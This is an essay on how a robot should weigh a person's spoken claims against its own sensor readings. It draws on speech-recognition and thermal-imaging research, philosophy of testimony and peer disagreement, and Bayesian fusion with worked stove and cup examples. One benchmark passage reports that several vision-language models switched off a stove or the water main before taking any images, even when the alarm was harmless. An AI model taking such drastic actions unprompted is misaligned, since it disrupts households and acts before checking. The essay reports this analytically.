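# How a robot should weigh a person's spoken claims against its own sensor readings

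## What a robot compares when a person contradicts its sensors

Robots, wearable devices and home assistants have sensors, and they also take in what people tell them. Sometimes the two conflict. A person says "the stove is off" while a thermal camera shows a hot plate, says the path is clear when a laser scanner detects an obstacle, or says the cup is in the cupboard when the camera shows a bare shelf. The robot (here, any AI system with sensors, whether or not it has a body) must then decide what to believe and what to do. Philosophers have long asked when a hearer may rely on another person's word, which they call testimony. Engineers treat the person's claim and the measurement as two noisy signals to combine. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people and machines come to rely on each other too much or too little.

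The stove is a useful running example because the person's claim and the sensor reading seem to contradict each other but often don't. Tracing each one from its source shows why. A spoken claim is a statement of fact that a person makes to the robot, and it reaches the robot as sound at a microphone. A sensor reading also comes from an instrument and the software that interprets it, and that software is usually extensive.

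### From sound to claim

Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, list four sources of uncertainty in a human report besides the vagueness of spatial words. In their example, a scientist helping a rover look for rocks mentions a good calcite specimen near the center of the crater. The first source is transmission, since noise or a bad microphone can turn "calcite" into "cow sight" and "crater" into "creator". The second is parsing, since software has to work out that one phrase names a rock and another a place on the map. The third is synonymy, or whether "near" means the same as "close to" and "next to". The fourth is correctness and target, or whether the scientist really saw calcite and, if so, which of the wanted rocks it was.

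When a person tells a robot something about a stove, the words can be misheard or lost more easily than one might expect. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) streamed recordings to eleven speech recognisers and sorted the mistakes into wrong words, missing words, added words and text invented where nobody had spoken. Two of the systems had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on speech in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered speech. When the researchers put a common speech detector in front of Whisper, an open recognition model, and discarded whatever the detector classed as silence, errors on whispered sentences rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Most of the English results come from a single reader, so the exact figures may not carry over to other voices, but the loss before recognition is a fault of the audio path and could affect anyone who speaks softly.

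An average error rate also doesn't show which words were lost. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 simulated medical consultations and passed the transcripts to a language model that wrote clinical notes. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of notes rated unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. One transcript dropped the "don't" when a patient said "I don't see" a rash. A robot could mishear "The stove isn't on" in the same way. Overlapping voices could also add words. One transcript had a patient with a sore ankle naming a diabetes drug that the patient never mentioned. In a home, the other voice may come from a television, and *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) lists television and radio crosstalk among the things that distant microphones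 handle badly. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) found that recognition also varies with the speaker's accent, age and speech impairments.

Even when the transcript is right, software still has to turn it into a claim about something. *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break each sentence into a target, a relation and a landmark, so "a bicycle is near building 2" becomes bicycle, near, building 2. "The stove is off" would become an object and a property. The robot must then match the object to an entry in its model of its surroundings, where the same green vessel might be listed as "mug" or "cup" (an example from *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, 2026). "The stove"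 could match several entries, because a stove has several plates and an oven that some people also call the stove. If the transcript is wrong, one misheard adjective can be enough to pick the wrong entry, as when "white" is transcribed as "wide" (*I Speak and You Find*, 2025).

Better microphones, set phrases and better language models can reduce the first three of Wakayama and Ahmed's uncertainties, but not the last. Even a perfectly transcribed and parsed sentence may describe some other object, or nothing at all, and their algorithm allows for both possibilities.

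### From heat to reading

It would be tempting to think that the thermal camera has the easier job. But it does not measure temperature. It measures infrared radiation, from which software works out a temperature, and Pan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Factors and Compensation Methods when Using Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement*, write the radiation that arrives at the detector as a sum of three parts:

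W = ετ·W(object) + (1 − ε)τ·W(surroundings) + (1 − τ)·W(air)

Here ε is the surface's emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how readily it radiates, and τ is the share of infrared that gets through the air, which steam lowers. The middle term is what the surface reflects. If ε is 0.2, as it can be for bare metal, the surroundings get four times the weight of the pan itself. Glass is also hard to read, because a warm patch on it may be its own heat or the reflection of a person standing nearby. *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025) calls separating the two a "highly ill-posed problem", meaning that different combinations of heat and reflection can produce the same image.

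In *ThermoAct*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a robot with an arm and a thermal camera. Its software scales the raw heat data between 20 and 35 °C and colours the result from dark purple for cool to yellowish white for warm. The coloured picture goes to a vision-language model (VLM) and a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLM, which takes images and text and outputs text, also receives an ordinary picture from the wrist camera and the user's request, and returns a list of short steps. The VLA takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Ten times a second, it produces six joint angles, a gripper setting and a flag for whether the step is complete. With this setup, the arm could find the warm cup among several and turn off a hot hair straightener. The scale works for cups, but stove plates at 60 °C and 300 °C are both above its upper limit and would presumably appear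 the same yellowish white.

Whatever the route, it should end in a belief state, the probabilities that the robot currently assigns to the ways the world might be. Deriving a belief state from a picture is uncertain. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks a VLM the same question, such as whether the cup is on the table, in several wordings. It treats inconsistent answers as a sign that the view is poor and that the robot should move. So when a person contradicts the sensors, the robot is comparing two interpretations, each several steps removed from the stove itself.

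### Hot is not the same as on

A claim and a reading conflict only if they concern the same thing at the same time and cannot both be true. "The stove is off" and "the plate is hot" do not conflict, because a plate stays hot after the stove is turned off. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated home for testing robots, cools a pan with a time constant of 250 seconds, so the gap between pan and room temperature shrinks to about 37% of its size every 250 seconds. A pan at 200 °C in a room at 20 °C then takes a little over ten minutes to fall to 35 °C. Throughout that time, a camera scaled like ThermoAct's would show the pan at the top of the range, even with the burner off. Appliance makers know that a cooktop can be hot when it is off, and Samsung fits an electric cooktop with a separate icon for residual heat.

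Researchers who need to know whether a burner is on therefore track changes in temperature or carbon dioxide. *Factors Impacting Range Hood Use in California Houses and Low-Income Apartments* took the end of cooking to be the moment when the temperature near the burner began to drop. Most of those drops were slow, between 0.2 and 0.5 °C a minute. *Activity Recognition in Residential Spaces with Internet of Things Devices* sorts thermal images of a stove into heating, steady and cooling states by the trend from frame to frame. A falling temperature is better evidence that a burner is off than any single reading, but turning the dial down or adding cold water would produce a similar drop for a while. For gas stoves, *Wireless Kitchen Fire Prevention System Using Electrochemical Carbon Dioxide Gas Sensor* infers that the burner is lit when carbon dioxide is above a threshold and still rising.

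Other apparent conflicts depend on what the person's words refer to. The speaker may mean the front plate while the camera points at the back one, or may have looked ten minutes ago, before somebody else started dinner. "Left" and "behind" depend on viewpoint. Some phrases are also imprecise, such as "next to" and "in front of". Sitdhipol and colleagues measured this imprecision by asking 56 people whether such phrases fitted marked points on maps. For a building with several entrances, the model they trained applied "in front of" to the area before each entrance. A robot that assumed one entrance would mistake a reference to another for a contradiction. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) point out that such a conflict need not mean that the person or the vision system is wrong, since each may have different information. Their experiments do not cover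 these conflicts.

### Who is better placed to know

Once a conflict looks genuine, how much weight the robot should give the person's claim depends largely on what the claim is about. For things in plain view, such as the position of a dial or a box in the hallway, a working sensor pointed at the right spot has an advantage because its reading is current, while people often speak from memory without noticing.

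The person is usually the better source on facts the robot's sensors cannot detect. A camera cannot see what is in an opaque jar, what stands behind a closed door or whether the plate was in use an hour ago, and the person who filled the jar generally knows what is in it. But that knowledge can become outdated. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Handle The Truth?*, imagine a baker who reaches for the sugar after a flatmate has swapped the containers, and gets salt. In their experiment, people watched coloured balls go into boxes and left the room, and an experimenter then swapped two of the balls. Everything these people later told the robot about the boxes was honest, but some of it was false. The robot corrected 50 of them and 42 did not accept the correction, which suggests that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their claim is up to date.

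People are a better authority on their own states and wishes than any camera. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, the robot read the labels on three medicine boxes but still had to ask which one the user wanted. The user wanted something for the stomach, which the robot could not have learned from the labels. The same applies to "I'm cold" or "I'm about to use that plate again", although the person may not end up using the plate.

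When a person and a robot classify something differently, neither classification should always prevail. If someone calls a mug a cup, the robot should adopt the word, because the speaker is only using it to pick out an object. But if someone calls a plate "just warm" and a safety rule depends on its temperature, the robot shouldn't adopt the description merely because the person used it. Even "off" can be a matter of classification, if one person counts a keep-warm setting as on and another doesn't.

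### What a sensor misses

A sensor can also miss an object in plain view, such as a glass door. Laser light may pass through the glass, bounce off it or come back too weakly to register, which according to *GlassGuard* (2026) produces phantom points or no detection at all. An ordinary camera mostly picks up the scene behind the glass. A robot can therefore map the door as open space when a person correctly says "there's a door there." Taking more readings with the same sensor won't help, because it will fail in the same way each time, but adding a sensor that works on different physics can. *GlassFormer* (Grover, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds radar, which reflects strongly off glass, and marks a spot as probable glass when the radar finds a surface and the depth camera measures either nothing or something well beyond it. This improved the overlap between predicted and actual glass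 from 0.49 to 0.59 in low light, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but made almost no difference in good light.

The bare shelf is a more common case of the same problem. Not seeing the cup is evidence that it is absent only to the extent that the robot would have seen it if it were there. Suppose the cup is in the cupboard 80% of the time. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. The camera can see half of the shelf, so it would miss the cup half the time if the cup were there, and would certainly find nothing if the cup were elsewhere. The probabilities of finding nothing in these two cases, 0.5 and 1, are the likelihoods. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "there" and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "elsewhere". The posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 0.4 out of 0.6, or about 67%, so the cup is still probably in the cupboard. If the robot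 had searched thoroughly enough to miss the cup only one time in twenty, the posterior would be about 17%.

A user asked Liu and Yang's robot for a box of digestive tablets. The robot did not see the box in its first view and said so. When the user asked for the same tablets again, the robot kept looking and found them after moving its camera three times. The comparison methods never moved the camera and chose the wrong boxes. Each method had only one trial, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

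### Belief and action

The same arithmetic applies to the stove. Shortly after cooking, a hot plate is nearly as likely with the burner off as with it on, so the reading should hardly change the robot's prior estimate that the burner is on. A robot that treats the reading as proof is making a mistake regardless of what the person says.

What the robot should do depends on the consequences of each possible mistake as well as on the posterior. A 10% chance that a burner is on under a pan of oil may justify going to look, but a 10% chance of fire during an ordinary dinner probably doesn't justify calling the fire service. ElMallah and colleagues built this into HomeLoop, where four of the tasks begin with the same smoke alarm. Its cause may be an overheating pan, a pan already on fire, normal cooking or a faulty sensor. The overheating pan ignites 170 seconds after the alarm, so looking first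 uses up time that the robot may need.

Of the six VLMs tested, the best scored 61.9%. Unnecessary interventions outnumbered missed ones by more than two to one. Three of the models switched off the stove or the water main before taking any images, even when the alarm had a harmless cause. The counts don't show why the models intervened unnecessarily. A model may have misjudged the cause of the alarm, or it may have assigned a fire a low probability but given too little weight to the harm of ruining dinner.

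## Whether a robot should believe people by default

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing them, or can believe them straight away unless something counts against it. Suppose a visitor tells a kitchen robot that a jar holds sugar, and the robot has never seen inside. On the first view, the robot needs grounds for trusting the visitor before it sweetens tea from the jar, while on the second it can do so immediately. Most of the debate concerns cases like this, where the hearer has only the speaker's word, so it needs adapting before it applies to cases where the robot also has sensor readings, such as a stove that looks hot.

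### Reasons first or trust first

The first position is called reductionism because it reduces trust in a speaker to other kinds of evidence. The hearer perceives an utterance, remembers how similar ones turned out and infers that this one is probably true. The idea goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who in *Of Miracles* (1748) rests our confidence in witnesses on "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". The hearer need not keep a tally of past reports. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that experience gives Hume's hearer knowledge of human nature, and Hume does appeal to the facts that people mostly remember well and feel shame when caught lying. The hearer can apply such knowledge to a speaker they have never met.

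Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want evidence only that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Critics call the global version circular, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the objection with a chain of informants. If I ask Bill to check Alice's word, and Carly to check Bill's, I either come back to Alice eventually or keep asking forever. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pressed this objection in 1992 and added that nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology.

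Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that trust in testimony as a whole can't be justified without relying on testimony, since everyone acquires language and much of their picture of the world by trusting adults. But she denies that a hearer needs such a justification. She calls testimony a "rag-bag category", and a person who is wrong about many things can still be right about what they had for breakfast. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer can go and see it. After a few such visits, the hearer has grounds, independent of anyone else's word, for trusting the friend about pets.

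Much of a robot's evidence for or against human testimony would itself rest on human testimony, because an object detector usually learns from pictures that people have labelled and a language model learns from text that people have written. A robot could compare thousands of claims with its own readings, as a person can't, but the result wouldn't be a fully independent measure of how often people are right. The robot can still manage the sort of local reduction Fricker has in mind, by checking claims on particular questions against sensors whose output nobody needs to label, such as a temperature probe on a hob.

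Non-reductionists think the hearer needs no such evidence. The classic statement is Thomas Reid's, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later selection of his work. Reid holds that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them. If belief in testimony came from reasoning, he argues, it would grow with experience, but children start by believing everything and become more selective as they gain experience. This argument doesn't apply to a robot, whose designers choose its default. But Reid also argues that without a default of belief, most people would be unable to find reasons for believing "the thousandth part of what is ...". A household robot that ignored every claim it couldn't confirm would be in much the same position, because much of what matters in a house is out of sight or has already happened.

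Coady defends a stronger thesis. According to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, he draws on Davidson and Wittgenstein to argue that many beliefs must be true for people to communicate at all. If speakers were usually wrong about the things in front of them, nobody could learn what their words meant. Fricker accepts that a language needs some minimum of truthfulness to survive, but she thinks it is quite low, and it doesn't limit how often any one speaker may lie. I think this reply is enough for a robot, because the robot has to decide whether to believe a particular person, and that minimum doesn't settle whether that person is truthful.

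Critics usually object that non-reductionism licenses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence for or against the report, and believing it seems irrational. Some non-reductionists reply that the hearer must also watch for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. Fricker answers that a duty to watch constantly for such signs is hardly different from the duty to assess the speaker that she herself defends.

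But watching speakers for signs that they are untrustworthy may not achieve much. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, draws on psychological research into lie detection and concludes that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Other philosophers dispute this reading of the evidence. In any case, Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence, and she grants that honest error shows much less in a speaker's manner than lying does. In the experiment by Hellou and colleagues, the people who misinformed a robot about swapped balls were all honest, so watching their faces would not have helped.

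Reductionism has the opposite problem of demanding too much. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable, yet she surely learns from them. Graham (2005), in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, points out that the same objections arise for perception. If people had to establish that their eyes were reliable before trusting them, without relying on their eyes to do it, they might never succeed. The demand seems excessive anyway, which suggests that we shouldn't make it of testimony either. But it is a reasonable demand to make of a robot's manufacturer, since engineers already calibrate cameras before relying on them and could also test how often people are right about whether a hob is on.

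Hybrid views combine parts of both positions. Fricker has suggested elsewhere that adults need positive reasons to trust a speaker but young children don't. Lackey holds that the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational, but that the speaker must also actually be reliable. Her view suits robots rather well, because the robot can look for anything that would make trust irrational, while its designers measure beforehand how reliable people are on the questions it will hear about.

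### What a contrary reading does

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates the two main positions, both reductionists and non-reductionists require that the hearer have no undefeated defeater, and reductionists also require positive reasons for belief. Reid had the condition about defeaters in mind when he wrote that judgement inclines to belief if "there is nothing put into the opposite scale".

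A contrary sensor reading counts against a person's claim. When the two genuinely conflict, neither the reductionist nor the non-reductionist lets the robot believe the person straight away, and the question becomes whether there is reason to discount the reading. Suppose someone says the path is clear, but the laser scanner detects an obstacle half a metre ahead. When the robot turns, the obstacle turns with it, because the scanner is detecting a cable hanging in front of it. The reading no longer counts against the claim. On the non-reductionist view, the robot may now believe the person by default again, but the reductionist still wants some reason to think that this person would know.

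A spoken claim can also defeat a sensor reading. In another of Lackey's cases, an optometrist tells a patient, Persia, that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. Persia ignores this, walks outside and sees a badger in the car park. The drops happen not to have affected her, and there really is a badger, but Lackey holds that Persia's belief is unjustified because she has no good reason to dismiss what the optometrist told her. Similarly, if someone told a robot that its lens was dirty, the robot could lose its justification for trusting its camera, even if the lens were clean. That would give a mistaken speaker a good deal of power over the robot, so the robot has reason to test its lens before discounting what the camera shows.

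Fricker calls these clashes Humean collisions, and says the hearer should use the estimate of the speaker's trustworthiness from before the surprising claim. If a robot first lowers its trust in the speaker because the claim contradicts the camera, and then uses that lower trust to weigh the claim against the camera, it has counted the same reading twice. The reverse mistake is to believe people only when the sensors independently establish what they say. On Fricker's account, that isn't learning from testimony, because the claim adds no support to what the hearer already knew.

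She advises hearers to explain why the speaker made the claim. When a reliable informant reports flying saucers, the hearer wonders whether the informant has gone crazy, been tricked, made a joke or actually seen them. A robot can likewise ask why someone said "the stove is off". The speaker may have just turned the dial, or may be assuming that whoever cooked lunch did so. The first explanation supports the claim and accounts for the heat, while the second gives the robot little reason to doubt its reading.

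### Should sensors simply win?

Many people first think a robot should trust its own sensors over what people tell it. Hume's essay "Of Miracles" opens with a similar argument, which John Tillotson, a seventeenth-century archbishop, made against the doctrine that Christ is really present in the bread and wine of communion. Tillotson argued that the apostles saw Christ's miracles themselves, but later believers have only the apostles' word. That testimony weakens as it passes from one person to the next, so it should not outweigh what believers' own senses tell them about the bread. The same argument can be applied to a robot.

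Premise 1: A sensor reading is first-hand evidence, and a spoken claim is second-hand.

Premise 2: First-hand evidence is stronger than second-hand evidence.

Premise 3: Weaker evidence can never overturn stronger evidence.

Conclusion: When a claim and a reading conflict, the robot should believe the reading.

Premise 1 separates perception from testimony too sharply. The robot perceives claims too, through a microphone, and Reid noted that in both perception and testimony the mind passes from a sign to the thing it signifies. When an object detector finds no cup, that result also depends partly on what thousands of human annotators were willing to label a cup. A laser distance measurement depends much less on what people have said, so the premise is closer to the truth for some sensors than for others.

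Tillotson supports premise 2 by arguing that evidence weakens in transmission. It does, but the speaker may have started with much more evidence than the robot has. Someone standing at an open cupboard can report what is inside with little loss, while a camera across the room has a poor view of it. Reid offers a better reason for preferring the senses. People sometimes lie, but "Nature never misleads us in this way", and errors of perception come from misinterpreting her signs. A thermal camera has no motive to deceive, but a robot can still misinterpret its reading and be wrong about a stove. Reid himself says that a sign becomes ambiguous when the circumstances are unknown.

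Premise 3 doesn't fit Hume's own method, even though he applauds Tillotson's argument. When evidence conflicts, Hume subtracts the weaker side from the stronger, and the stronger prevails "but still with a diminution of its force". A robot that sides with its camera should therefore be less confident than it was before the person spoke. Weak evidence can also accumulate. Reid thought that the agreement of many disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded might be irresistible. Three family members who come in separately and mention the same cup are a modest example.

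As a rule of thumb, a working sensor with a clear view should still usually count for more than a casual remark. But it counts for more because of the clear view, and a person can have a clear view too.

### Should the robot meet the person halfway?

If neither the person's claims nor the robot's sensor readings have automatic priority, the robot might treat the person as an equal. Philosophers call disagreements between equals "peer disagreement."

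Premise 1: The person and the robot are equally reliable on the question.

Premise 2: Equally reliable parties who disagree should give each other's conclusions the same weight as their own.

Conclusion: The robot should move halfway towards the person's view, or suspend judgement.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the second premise, known as the equal weight view, and David Christensen has similarly defended splitting the difference. Elga argues that denying the equal weight view leads to an absurdity. Suppose a robot sides with itself in every disagreement and records an error by the person each time. After fifty disagreements, its log shows fifty human errors and none of its own, although nobody has checked a single case. It would be absurd for the robot to conclude from this log that it is more reliable than the person. This seems to be a practical danger for robots,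 because such a log is easy to automate.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, accepts that equal weight gives the right answer in some cases. If two equally good observers watch a horse race and each sees a different horse win, both should suspend judgement until they learn more. But he objects that equal weight is based only on the opinions and leaves out what the evidence supports. Suppose the robot and the person look at the same thermal image, which in fact supports a 20% probability that the burner is on. The robot says 20% and the person, misreading the colours, says 80%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, so the misreading counts as much as the correct reading. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, both should weigh the image as well as the two opinions, so the robot need not move as far.

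A defender of equal weight can reply that the robot doesn't know that its own reading of the image is the correct one. Rechecking that reading won't settle the question, because the reading is what is in dispute. This reply seems right as advice to a robot during a disagreement, while Kelly seems right about which belief the evidence supports. Designers can test the software in advance on images whose correct interpretation they know, and the results give the robot a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on the disputed image.

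The first premise is the weaker one, because peers in Kelly's discussion have the same evidence and similar reliability, and a person and a robot in a kitchen rarely do. The person may remember turning the dial, while the robot has a temperature reading. Combining this evidence with Bayes' rule makes more sense than averaging their conclusions, which would lose the difference between the two pieces of evidence. Their reliability also varies with the question, since the robot may be much better at judging temperatures and much worse at knowing which jar has the sugar. Elga extends the view to such cases by giving more weight to a superior's opinion and less to an inferior's.

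Equal weight also has apparent exceptions, where it seems reasonable to keep one's own view when a peer disagrees. Bogardus (2009), in *A vindication of the equal-weight view*, explains them by distinguishing between what one knows from reports and what one knows by direct acquaintance. It isn't obvious that these exceptions apply to a robot, because the software that chooses its actions often receives the detector's output as a label and a confidence score, which looks a lot like a report.

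### Can a person's word replace the reading?

A person knows far more than the robot about some questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two people who identify a plant as poison oak. One lives nearby and knows a little about plants, and the other has a doctorate in plant biology and studies this species. If a garden robot's image classifier labels the plant harmless, the specialist's word should clearly count for more. Linda Zagzebski thinks it should go further and replace the listener's own reasons for belief, adapting the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the subject's own reasons for action.

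Premise 1: On some questions the person is an authority for the robot.

Premise 2: An authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons and is not simply added to them.

Conclusion: On those questions the robot should believe the person and set its reading aside.

Premise 2, which philosophers call pre-emption, is attractive if the classifier adds nothing the botanist lacks. If she is right more often than the classifier, a robot that overrules her whenever the classifier is confident enough may do worse in the long run than one that always defers. But a robot often has information she lacks, such as a close-up of the underside of a leaf.

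Lackey objects that pre-emption fails when an authority says something terrible. Suppose an otherwise reliable pastor tells a parishioner that women are inherently inferior to men. If his word has replaced all her other reasons, she has nothing left with which to reject the claim, and pre-emption implies that she could be justified in believing him. She also can't work out that the pastor is no authority on that subject, because she would need her own reasons to do so, and pre-emption has taken them away. Lackey prefers to treat an authority's word as a very strong reason to be weighed with the rest. In the garden this gives the same answer as Zagzebski's view, since the botanist's word outweighs the classifier's output. The two views differ only when the other reasons are strong too, which is when it would be worst for a robot to have discarded them.

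Elga's account of complete deference shows how a robot can defer to a person without discarding its own sensor readings. A robot that treats someone as what Elga calls a guru believes what it expects that person would believe if they also had the robot's extra evidence. Suppose someone says "the stove is off" without having seen the robot's thermal image. The robot would have to estimate what that person would think after seeing the image, rather than simply accept the claim. The easiest way to find out is usually to tell them what the image shows.

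Premise 1 also needs care, because a person may be an authority on one question in a conversation but not on the next.

### Four cases

A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer. Critics of local reductionism use this case because the traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger. Reductionists such as Tim Kenyon reply that the traveller still knows something about the setting. A delivery robot asking for directions could rely on similar knowledge, for instance that people who live on a street usually know which way the numbers run. If the robot's map disagrees with the answer, sensor priority doesn't help, because a stored map isn't a current reading and is largely other people's testimony. Equal weight first requires an estimate of the stranger's reliability, and treating the stranger as an authority would be a guess.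 The content of the answer may help more than any of these three arguments. Unlike a bare "turn left", "that road closed this morning" explains why the map would be wrong.

Hume's discussion of miracles is about testimony that conflicts with nearly everything the hearer has experienced. When someone reports that a dead man has come back to life, Hume asks whether it would be more miraculous for the report to be false or for the event to have happened, and he rejects the greater miracle. This leaves little room for pre-emption, in which a speaker's word replaces the hearer's own evidence. Hume quotes a Roman saying about Cato, who was famous for his integrity: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato."

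But Hume also mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and says he "reasoned justly" even though he was wrong. Frost was unlike anything the prince had experienced, but it didn't contradict his experience, since he had never seen water in a cold climate. Robots will often be in the same position. A robot that has learned about stoves from electric coils will expect a burner that is on to be hot, so a person who says "it's on" beside a cool glass surface will seem mistaken. The person could easily be right if the stove is an induction hob, which heats the pan directly. Whether a robot should reject a strange claim therefore depends partly on whether its training covered the relevant conditions.

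Fricker allows hearers to presume that a speaker is competent, while staying alert for signs to the contrary, on matters people are nearly always right about. Her examples include familiar objects in view, very recent events in one's own life and basic facts such as where one works. An owner's claims about her home can be of this kind. Suppose a robot vacuum stops because its downward-facing infrared sensor detects a drop, and the owner says, "That's not a step, it's the black rug." A robot that gives its sensor priority will stay where it is, and one that weighs both equally will be unable to decide. But the owner has walked across that floor for years, and dark surfaces reflect so little infrared that they can register as a drop. Her claim explains the reading as well as contradicting it, so the reading is no longer a good reason to doubt her. The robot should still be more careful at the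 top of a staircase, since Fricker notes that hearers check more when a mistake would have serious consequences. The presumption also doesn't cover where the pipes run behind the wall, which many owners don't know.

The case for pre-emption is strongest when a patient reports pain. Fricker thinks that even a notoriously inaccurate person can be relied on about whether they have a headache. If a care robot's camera classifies a patient's face as relaxed but the patient reports pain, the argument from first-hand evidence favours the patient, who feels the pain while the camera records only an expression. The two aren't peers on this question either. A patient who says that nothing hurts is harder to assess, because someone who badly wants to go home may not be sincere. A grimace is then some evidence of pain, and the robot would be wrong to discard it. The patient's authority also covers only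 the pain itself. "It's only indigestion" is a claim about the cause, and an abnormal trace on a heart monitor counts against it however sure the patient is.

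## How to combine a claim and a reading in one probability

Bayes' rule lets a robot weigh a person's claim and a sensor reading on the same scale. When the two point in opposite directions, the rule is easiest to follow in odds, which compare the probability that a statement is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 80%, for instance, is odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

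odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again by its own likelihood ratio, as long as the two pieces are independent given whether the statement is true. If the stove is off, for example, independence means the camera is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong than when the person is right.

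### The stove in odds

Suppose a robot enters the kitchen with no idea whether the burner is on, so the odds are 1 to 1. Its thermal camera reads "hot". Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the camera reads "hot" 95% of the time when the burner is on and 10% of the time when it is off. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 in favour of "on", and on this evidence alone the probability that the burner is on is about 90%.

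Then someone standing at the stove says it is off. Say that people in that position answer "off" 98% of the time when the stove is off and 5% of the time when it is on. Their claim has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6 in favour of "off", so

odds that the stove is off = 1 × (1 / 9.5) × 19.6 ≈ 2.06

which is a probability of about 0.67. The robot should lean towards the person, but with a one in three chance that the burner is on.

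If the same person calls out the same words from another room, they are just as honest but less able to know whether the stove is off, so their claim might have a ratio of only 4. The odds that the stove is off fall to 4 / 9.5 ≈ 0.42, a probability of about 0.30, so the robot should now favour the camera's reading.

The other numbers matter as much. Ten minutes after dinner, a plate might read hot 90% of the time even with the burner off. The reading's ratio then drops to about 1.06, and the claim from the person at the stove brings the probability of "off" to 95%. If it is instead three in the morning, when the stove is off on 95 nights out of 100, the original ratios put the probability of "off" at over 97%.

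A manufacturer can measure the camera's two percentages by pointing it at stoves known to be on or off. The speaker's are harder to measure, partly because the 98% assumes that somebody asked. People rarely announce that a stove is off. If they do so 2% of the time when it is off and 0.1% of the time when it is on, the ratio is 20, almost the same as before, and only the ratio affects the combined probability. But the two rates may not fall by the same factor when nobody asks. A person who mentions the stove on the way out of the house may have just checked it, or may be trying to reassure themselves.

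### Claims that may describe something else

The 5% in the stove example combines different failures. The speaker may have misread the dial or may be talking about another burner. Wakayama and Ahmed handle both with a hidden variable, which works as follows for a single object.

Let x be the object's location, D the claim, and p(x) the robot's belief state before the claim, with all sensor readings so far included. The variable θ is 1 if the claim describes the object and 0 if it doesn't. The robot can't observe θ, so it works out both cases.

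If θ = 1, the robot updates in the usual way:

p(x | D, θ = 1) = p(D | x) p(x) / Λ

Here Λ is the sum of p(D | x) p(x) over all locations. It measures the claim's fit, which is the probability, given the robot's current belief, that someone describing the right object would say this.

If θ = 0, the claim carries no information about the object, and the belief stays at p(x). The robot's new belief is a mixture of the two results:

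p(x | D) = γ₀ p(x) + (1 − γ₀) p(x | D, θ = 1)

The weight γ₀ is the probability that the claim is false, now that the robot has heard it. Before the claim, that probability was the speaker's false-claim rate, f. Wakayama and Ahmed assume that a speaker who isn't describing the object is equally likely to use any of the H labels in the vocabulary, so each label has probability 1/H. Bayes' rule then gives

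γ₀ = (f / H) / (f / H + (1 − f) Λ)

which is the form in Wakayama and Ahmed (2023), in *Observation-Augmented Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Robotic Search and Exploration*, a follow-up about a lander choosing where to dig on an icy moon.

Suppose a speaker has a false-claim rate of 0.1 and a vocabulary of eight labels. If the claim's fit is 0.5, γ₀ is 0.0125 / 0.4625, or about 0.03. If the fit is 0.01, γ₀ is 0.0125 / 0.0215, or about 0.58. The robot therefore doubts the same speaker about twenty times more when the claim clashes with what it already believes. When the fit is below 1/8, hearing the claim makes the robot doubt the speaker more than it did before.

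In a kitchen, the eight labels could be eight places for a cup. If people describing the right cup always name the right place, the fit is the robot's prior probability for that place. A robot that gives the table 50% and hears "it's on the table" should move to about 99%. If it gives the cupboard 1% and hears "it's in the cupboard", it should move to about 42%. A robot that took either claim at face value would move to 100%.

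This avoids the double counting that Fricker warned against, because f stays at 0.1 throughout and the extra doubt follows from Bayes' rule. The robot can get the same 42% without a hidden variable. If the cup is in the cupboard, the robot hears "cupboard" with probability 0.9 + 0.0125, and if the cup is elsewhere, with probability 0.0125. The ratio is 73, and multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by 73 gives a probability of 42%.

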